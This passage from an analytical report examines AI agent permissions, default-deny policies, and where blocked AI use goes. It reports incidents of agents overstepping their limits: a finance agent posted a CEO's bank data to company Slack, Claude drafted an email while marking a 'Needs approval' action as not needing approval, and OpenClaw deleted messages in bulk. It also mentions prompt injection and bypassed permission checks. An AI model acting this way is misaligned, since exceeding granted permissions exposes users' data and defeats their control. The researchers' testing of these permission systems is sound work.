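A service can remove the most dangerous actions for everyone by not offering them. Equals Money, a payments company, runs an MCP server that lets customers retrieve their data but not start payments, according to Faye (2026), in *Equals Money limits MCP server access to data, not payments*. This protects careless customers as well as careful ones, because there is no payment tool to switch on. But customers who want an agent to pay routine bills have to find another way.

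### The bank balance in the company Slack

An agent with read-only access can still do harm if it can send what it reads to others. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a personal finance agent on Grok Bot to produce a monthly report on his bank accounts. According to Heaton, the agent had read-only access, and Mac wanted its reports to appear only in "My Personal Exec Team", a chat group for his agents.

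On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report to the "Exec-team" channel of Mac's company Slack. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac's posts on X, in which he wrote that the message went out under his own name with a detailed breakdown of his spending, covering his credit card payments and the drains for a home gym he was building in a barn. Mac's head of product messaged him, assuming he had meant to post the company's balance. When Mac confronted the bot, it took the blame and said it would delete the post if it was still there.

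No attacker was involved. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of his agents shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reports that they also shared one cloud computer. The finance agent could therefore post to Slack, though it had no reason to for its job, and the report went to the wrong place because two names were similar.

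The read-only bank permission did limit the damage, since the agent couldn't move money out of the account. But Mac could hardly have prevented the leak by narrowing that permission further, because the agent needed the balances to write its report. The access it didn't need was to Slack. If each agent had had its own connections, the finance agent couldn't have reached the channel, and the same confusion over names would have produced an error message. Mac responded by disconnecting everything, including his calendars and payment accounts, so he also lost the uses that had caused no trouble.

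### Better permission systems

Researchers have proposed many ways to give users finer control. Michael and Roesner found 30 candidate papers by starting with influential work on agent security and following its citations. They kept the 21 that offered a concrete way for users to set permissions for agents with tools, then compared how each system lets users state what they want, turns this into rules, and enforces them.

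Three aims recur in these 21 proposals. Twelve try to save the user work, for example by accepting instructions in plain English or predicting what the user would allow. Eleven define their rules in a precise formal language. Twelve use deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code or the user decides, rather than an AI model that an attacker might manipulate. None achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

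Some of the proposals use information flow control, which could have stopped the leak to Slack. The system labels data and tools as private or public, and blocks only the flow of private data to public tools. If Mac's bank balance had been labeled private and the Slack channel public, the system would have refused the post whatever the channel was called. But in the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, users can often label only their own requests, not outside data or tools. Somebody else would have had to label the bank and Slack correctly.

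Another proposal, MiniScope, calculates the smallest set of permissions that a task needs. This would help a user who would otherwise approve a long list of permissions, but it would help the bookkeeper less if the smallest permission for reading mail still covered the whole mailbox.

Michael and Roesner also tested Claude, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), Codex and two modes of ChatGPT. They set up test accounts, granted a few permissions, gave the agents tasks under each setting, and then tried to revoke the permissions. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though its permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the action as not needing approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. Anthropic now refers users to instructions for making Claude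 always ask before it uses a particular tool.

In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. A new session started without the access, but reopening the old one restored it. These findings show that a setting may not do what its label suggests. The study was qualitative and measured no error rates for the commercial agents or the proposals, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

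*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* gives error rates for software that predicts which data a person would let an agent share. The researchers asked 205 people recruited online to train an imaginary personal assistant, using scenarios from areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Their software combined a language model that learned from each person's earlier answers with a method that drew on the answers of similar people.

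The predictions matched people's choices 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when the software predicted only where it was confident. Accuracy was 66.9% when the software had no earlier answers from a person to learn from, so new users would get the worst protection.

Accuracy of 85% is less impressive when an agent needs many pieces of data. If a task involves ten decisions and errors are independent, the software gets all ten right only 20% of the time (0.851¹⁰). At 94.4% accuracy, it does so 56% of the time. Some mistakes would only withhold data the user was happy to share, but others would reveal something private.

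Participants often allowed too much or too little, so software that copied them perfectly would copy their mistakes. They were also answering questions about an imaginary assistant, and might treat their own medical records differently. The software predicts only whether to share data, not whether an agent should delete a file or make a payment.

### Does default-deny reduce incidents?

The evidence that default-deny limits access is much stronger than the evidence that it prevents harm. Microsoft reports that unregistered MCP servers have declined under its internal rules and that its staff resolve incidents faster, but it publishes no figures for either. No study appears to have counted agent incidents at the same organisations before and after they adopted default-deny.

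Microsoft's changes to employee consent would make such a study possible. It blocked employees from approving outside apps' access to files in August 2025 and to mail in late October. For about two months, the same organisations had default-deny for files but not for mail. Suppose incidents involving outside apps fell from 40 to 30 for files in that period but rose from 40 to 44 for mail. If both counts would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the policy would have prevented about 14 incidents.

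Two months is a short time, though, and existing permissions would have hidden part of the effect. Researchers could cover a longer period by comparing organisations on Microsoft's managed policy with those that had written their own. The second group probably has more active administrators, so its incidents might have followed a different trend anyway. In either study, researchers would also need to count incidents on private accounts and other routes, because the restrictions might move incidents there rather than prevent them.

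Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic could also help by publishing how many app requests administrators refuse, and how often they approve a request with less access than the employee wanted. If administrators approve 98% of the apps that employees request, default-deny mostly adds a delay, unless the prospect of a review discourages employees from requesting risky ones.

### When a platform refuses outside agents

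The company that holds the data may also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, reports that American banks have started rewriting their terms of service to ban personal agents. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, adds that banks are telling customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks it.

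The banks have a serious security argument. An agent that signs in with a customer's password can do anything the customer can, including moving money, because a password can't be scoped to particular actions. The bank may not be able to tell whether the customer, the agent or a thief is giving the instructions. Barmann reports that banks have already seen agents do things that nobody authorised.

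But a bank also benefits if customers have to visit its own app. An agent could compare savings rates every morning and move the customer's money to a competitor. A total ban stops that agent and agents that only read balances, along with the dangerous ones. Equals Money's server suggests that a financial company can let agents read account data without letting them make payments, although a large retail bank has many more customers to protect and more fraud to deal with.

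In the earlier model, refusing to cover losses differs from a ban because it raises *k*, the share of the harm that falls on whoever decides to deploy the agent. Customers who know about the rule have a reason to connect less or choose a safer agent. But many won't read the new terms, and the agent's maker still bears none of the loss.

Online shops face the same conflict. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon argued that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary browser and put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that customers were entitled to choose their own assistant and that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements. Both could be right, since Amazon can't apply special limits to agents it can't recognise, and it does earn money from advertisements that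 an agent would ignore.

The EU's Digital Markets Act addresses this conflict for phones. It requires the largest platforms to let competing services, including assistants, use the same operating system features as their own services do. Platforms may restrict this access to protect the integrity of the system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. By that standard, a phone maker could probably require a rival assistant to identify itself and ask before reading messages. The phone maker would find it harder to justify blocking the rival from messages altogether while its own assistant reads them, unless it could show that the rival posed a risk that narrower permissions wouldn't fix.

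## Where does blocked use go?

When a bank, an employer or a government blocks an AI tool, some people stop using it and others find a way around the block. Whether the block reduces harm depends on how much of the blocked use reappears elsewhere and how much riskier the new route is (*d* and *m* in the earlier harm formula). No study appears to have measured either for workplace agents. The nearest evidence suggests that some people look for a way around a block within days, but not all of the blocked use reappears elsewhere.

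### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The block was sudden and applied only in Italy, so researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who kept their access.

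Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, did this with about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The 50% figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only users who listed an organisation on their profile. These users had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the block cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

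Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They added Spain, followed more than 36,000 users and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it began. This time they found no clear effect on overall output. Less experienced users (those with newer accounts) became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users did slightly less routine work, such as resolving reported problems. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's coding mistakes had been slowing beginners down, but say it may also just have distracted them.

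For displacement, the fact that output changed matters more than whether it rose or fell. If every Italian developer had regained access to ChatGPT immediately, the beginners' work should have stayed the same, so some use seems to have stopped, at least for a few days. The effect on beginners peaked two days after the block and then shrank, which could mean that they were regaining access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs of people getting around the block. The easiest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Another was Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several computers. The researchers used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block.

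On the first working day, Italian Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. The scale is relative, with 100 marking the busiest day of the period. The number of people using ordinary Tor connections barely changed, but use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder for firewalls to recognise, rose by about 10% and stayed higher all week.

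This is good evidence that some people looked for a way round the block and some found one, but it doesn't show what share of ChatGPT's Italian users did so. People who already had a VPN didn't need to search for one, some who searched may have given up, and the researchers had no daily data on VPN use. The block also didn't cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so developers could keep using it. Neither measure would pick up a switch to Copilot.

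### From a country to a workplace

Employees should be less likely to get around a company's block on an agent than Italians were to get around the 2023 ChatGPT ban. An Italian could set up a VPN at home without breaking any employer's rule. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices, and an employee who ignores a ban risks a warning or worse. But a company's block usually covers only its own devices and network, so an employee can often reach the same service on a personal phone without any special software.

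A VPN gave Italians back the product they had lost, but a private agent may not be able to connect to a work mailbox if the company has restricted outside apps in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. The employee would then have to copy documents across by hand or let the agent use a browser that is already signed in.

The Italian case is least useful for judging how much riskier the new route is. A person who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was still using the same chatbot, so the risk probably changed little, apart from having to trust the VPN operator. An employee who moves from a company agent to a private one is no longer subject to the administrator's limits on tools or the list of approved connectors, and the company loses any record of what the agent does. An agent can also take actions such as sending an email, whereas the chatbot of 2023 mostly produced text for people to read.

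### How much AI use at work is unapproved?

Companies often use the term "shadow AI" for AI that staff use without permission. Most of the figures on it come from surveys, and most of those surveys come from companies that sell something to deal with it. It helps to separate surveys of what people think or intend from surveys of what they have done.

Opinion is the weakest evidence for this purpose. In a survey by the cloud software vendor Nutanix, cited in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026), 87% of executives believed that shadow AI creates business risk. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, from the access-control vendor Okta, found that 65% of knowledge workers expected to use more AI tools in the next six months, but this is an intention and doesn't distinguish approved tools from unapproved ones. Okta also reports that 68% of workers already use AI agents, though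 some of them may have been thinking of an ordinary chatbot.

PagerDuty (2026), which sells software for handling technical failures, had Wakefield Research survey 1,250 office workers in non-technical roles at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Of those who had ever used AI for work, 66% had used AI tools that they believed company policy didn't allow. Hale (2026), in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*, reports that workers also shared sensitive business and customer information with public AI tools.

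The 66% is a share of people, so someone who tried a forbidden chatbot once counts the same as someone who relies on one every day. It also depends on what people believed about the rules, and many don't know them. In a survey by WalkMe, whose software guides staff through other programs, 34% of workers didn't know which AI tools their employer had approved, according to Fortune (2026). PagerDuty's figure may therefore include people who broke no rule and leave out people who broke one without knowing it.

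Even an accurate figure wouldn't show that blocking caused the unapproved use. Suppose 300 employees use a chatbot that their firm has no policy on. The firm bans it, and 200 of them stop. The firm now has 100 unapproved users, up from none, even though the ban cut use by two-thirds.

A firm can also have plenty of unapproved use that began before any block. Suppose 300 of a firm's 1,000 staff use a private agent, and the firm then withdraws an approved agent from 400 others. If 60 of those 400 switch to a private agent, the firm will find in a survey that 36% of staff use unapproved AI, even though only 15% of the blocked users switched. The firm can calculate the 15% only if it knows how many people used private agents before the block.

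PagerDuty's comparison by company size has the same problem. At companies with 1,500 employees or more, 72% of respondents had used tools they thought were forbidden, compared with 60% at smaller ones. Larger companies may block more tools and so push more people to other routes, or they may have more rules that people can break.

Survey figures differ on how often employers warn or discipline workers over AI use. PagerDuty found that 48% of those who had used unauthorised AI had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. That would be about 32% of everyone who had used AI for work. In WalkMe's survey, only 21% of workers reported ever being warned about AI policy. The two surveys covered different groups of workers and asked different questions, but the gap is still a reason to distrust any single figure. How many workers were warned also matters for displacement,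 because a warning is unlikely to have driven workers elsewhere if they never received it.

Network measurements avoid some of these problems because they record which AI services a company's computers contact, without relying on memory or honesty. But they miss much of the displacement. If an employee moves from a blocked website on a work laptop to the same website on a phone, the company's records show one fewer user. To measure displacement, a firm would have to combine its network records with anonymous surveys taken before and after the block. It would also have to look inside the approved products, where people can avoid friction by changing a setting, as Claude Code users do when they start sessions with permission checks bypassed.

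### OpenClaw, an agent outside company control

OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent whose users leaked secrets in public workspaces, shows how quickly an unapproved way to use agents can become available. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released it as Clawdbot. Users can run it on their own computer or a rented server without a company administrator enabling it, and it can work with email, calendars, files and the command line.

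*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) attributes the project's rapid adoption to convenience and low setup cost. GitHub stars show interest more than use, but by May 2026, five months after its first commit, the project had more than 360,000, the sixth most on the site.

Internet scans give a more direct but incomplete count. OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but some owners open it to the whole internet so they can reach it from elsewhere, and scanning companies can then find it. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, which sells internet scan data, describes growth from about 1,000 such installations to 21,639 in under a week at the end of January 2026. SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, soon found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *What Censys's OpenClaw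 Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026), an independent blog post, gives later counts from both companies. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a much larger count.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Installations reachable from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| First day of scanning | SecurityScorecard | About 40,000 |
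| February peak | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys data | 63,070 |
| Late March | Live checks cited in *ASTELD* | More than 500,000 |

The last two figures describe almost the same moment but differ by a factor of eight, so the methods must differ a great deal. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks as owners responded to security warnings, but it compares counts from different scanners (135,000 and 63,070). Of the two counts that use Censys data, the one from March is nearly three times the one from January, although they used different searches and so aren't strictly comparable either. SecurityScorecard also saw the number keep growing after its first scan, which it found unusual because exposure to a flaw normally shrinks as people install the fix.

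None of these figures is the number of OpenClaw users. Scans miss careful owners who keep the agent closed to the internet. An owner who closes the connection after reading a warning disappears from the next scan, even if they use the agent just as much. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at only 28,663 internet addresses, so some owners may have been running several.

### How risky is the new route?

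Most of the reachable installations that Censys found required a token before a visitor could do anything. SecurityScorecard still judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable. *ASTELD* cites a report that attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 installations through known flaws in late March, which would be about 3% of the 500,000 in the same report.

An attacker who takes over an OpenClaw installation gets access to whatever its owner connected to it. OpenClaw needs keys for an AI model and passwords or tokens for each service it uses, and it often has access to the owner's files. It can also install skills written by strangers or change its own code, so the agent could be different within days of an employer's review.

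*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) identified 521 weaknesses from complaints in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues, using a standard list of software flaws. Problems with access, such as overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%. Exposed data or systems made up 18.4%, and injection, which includes hidden instructions to the agent, made up 16.7%. These are shares of reported problems, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user comes to harm.

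An agent can cause harm without an attacker, even when its user is likely to know the risks better than most. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw when it suddenly began deleting messages in bulk.

But estimating *m* also requires an incident rate for approved agents. If they caused two serious incidents a year for every 1,000 users and OpenClaw caused six, *m* would be three. Nobody seems to have published both rates. *m* would also depend heavily on what people connect to the agents. OpenClaw on a spare laptop with no work accounts may be safer for an employer than an approved agent that can read and send company mail. On a work laptop with a signed-in browser, OpenClaw could be far more dangerous.

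### What happened after the bans

In February 2026, the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told staff that they were restricting internal use of OpenClaw, according to Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026). Kakao said it wanted to protect company information. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* says the companies blocked OpenClaw within their networks and that its use kept growing, but gives no figures.

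In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some of these people said staff had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that some employees also could not install it on personal phones that used the company's network. This blocks one of the easiest workarounds, though the rule presumably doesn't cover a phone on its own mobile connection.

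There is some evidence that people stopped using OpenClaw. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that sellers on Chinese resale sites began charging to uninstall it. Their customers may have been obeying the ban or worried by the publicity, and the existence of the service doesn't show how many people bought it.

Evidence also suggests that use continued in China, though not necessarily among the people affected by the ban. CyberDesserts found that on 31 March, nearly three weeks after news of the restrictions, about half of the 63,070 installations were on servers belonging to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. These were rented machines of the kind developers and start-ups use, not computers in government offices. CyberDesserts concludes that commercial use had not slowed, but a single count can't show a trend. Local governments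 in Shenzhen and Wuxi were also subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw, so use outside the state sector might have grown with or without a ban inside it.

The growth of OpenClaw therefore doesn't show that the bans failed. If a bank's 10,000 employees all removed it while 50,000 developers elsewhere installed it, the total number of users would rise even though the ban had worked. Measuring displacement would require finding out what those 10,000 employees did next, including at home.

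### What research on crime suggests

Criminologists have studied the same problem for longer. When a town puts better locks on some houses, burglars may give up, or they may go to the next street. In a widely cited paper, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by making it harder or riskier in a particular setting. Deliberate friction does something similar for agents.

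Of more than 200 available evaluations, 102 allowed some check on whether crime had moved. Those 102 contained 574 observations, because one project can be checked for movement to other places, times or types of crime. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crimes that the project hadn't targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American research centre, adds that where displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the gains.

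The 26% is the share of observations in which reviewers saw evidence consistent with displacement, however much or little crime had moved, so it isn't an estimate of *d*. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the figures as a general guide. Crime can also move somewhere the evaluators didn't look, just as an employee can switch to a phone the company doesn't monitor.

The finding counts against the assumption that people always get round a block. Many burglaries happen because the opportunity was easy, and the same is probably true of much unapproved AI use. Someone who installed OpenClaw out of curiosity may not bother to buy a second computer for it.

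Benefits might also spread, for similar reasons. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* attributes the effect partly to offenders' uncertainty about how far the extra risk extends. For example, burglaries fell across the whole Kirkholt housing estate, not only in the houses given extra protection. Employees are often unsure how far an AI policy extends, so a ban on OpenClaw might also stop them from pasting client records into a private chatbot. It might equally scare them away from tools the company wants them to use. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, nobody yet knows how to spread benefits this way deliberately.

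The comparison with burglary is weaker on effort. A burglar takes a new risk with every house, but an employee who sets up a private agent once can use it every day and send colleagues the instructions. If a manager bans an agent but keeps the deadline that made it attractive, the employee still has a reason to use it. Agents may also try another route themselves when one is closed, since, as Ward notes, they can find unusual ways to reach a goal.

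Displaced crime and displaced agent use also differ in the harm they do. A burglary on the next street does about as much damage as the one it replaced, so partial displacement still leaves the town better off. With agents, the new route may be several times as risky, and then even modest displacement could cancel the benefit of blocking the old one.

### Does an easy approved route bring people back?

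A common reply is that companies should offer staff an approved agent instead of only blocking unapproved ones. If staff can get a good agent through the company in five minutes, few will want to maintain their own. Software companies have a commercial interest in this argument, and Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that several were preparing "enterprise-ready" versions of OpenClaw. According to CyberDesserts, Nvidia's version, NemoClaw, isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, enforces company policies and controls which outside addresses the agent can contact.

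The argument is plausible, but the before-and-after evidence is thin. Microsoft reports a decline in unregistered MCP servers after it changed several things at once, so the effect of the approved list alone is unknown. ChatGPT's return to Italy in late April 2023 offers a possible test. If people return to a route once it reopens, Italian use of Tor bridges should have fallen again that week, but Kreitmeir and Raschky's data end on 7 April. Google searches for VPNs would be less useful, since people stop searching once they have one.

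Companies may be able to solve part of the problem at little expense by telling workers which tools are approved, since 34% of those in WalkMe's survey don't know. For other workers, the approved tool has to do what their private one does. An employee who uses OpenClaw to answer routine email gains little from a company agent that can only summarise it. The company must then either let its agent send mail, with the risk that brings, or accept that some employees will keep using their own.

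A good approved route will also attract people who weren't using an agent. Suppose 100 employees run private agents, each with an expected harm of $300 a year, for a total of $30,000. The company introduces an approved agent with an expected harm of $100 per user, and 60 of the 100 switch. Harm from the original group falls to $18,000, with $6,000 from those who switched and $12,000 from the 40 who didn't. If 150 colleagues then start using the approved agent, they add $15,000, and the total rises to $33,000.

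In this example, unsanctioned use has fallen by 60%, but total expected harm has risen by 10%. The company may still be right to offer the agent, because 250 people now benefit from an agent, up from 100, and the average risk per person is lower. But if the company reported only the fall in private agents, harm would seem to have fallen too.
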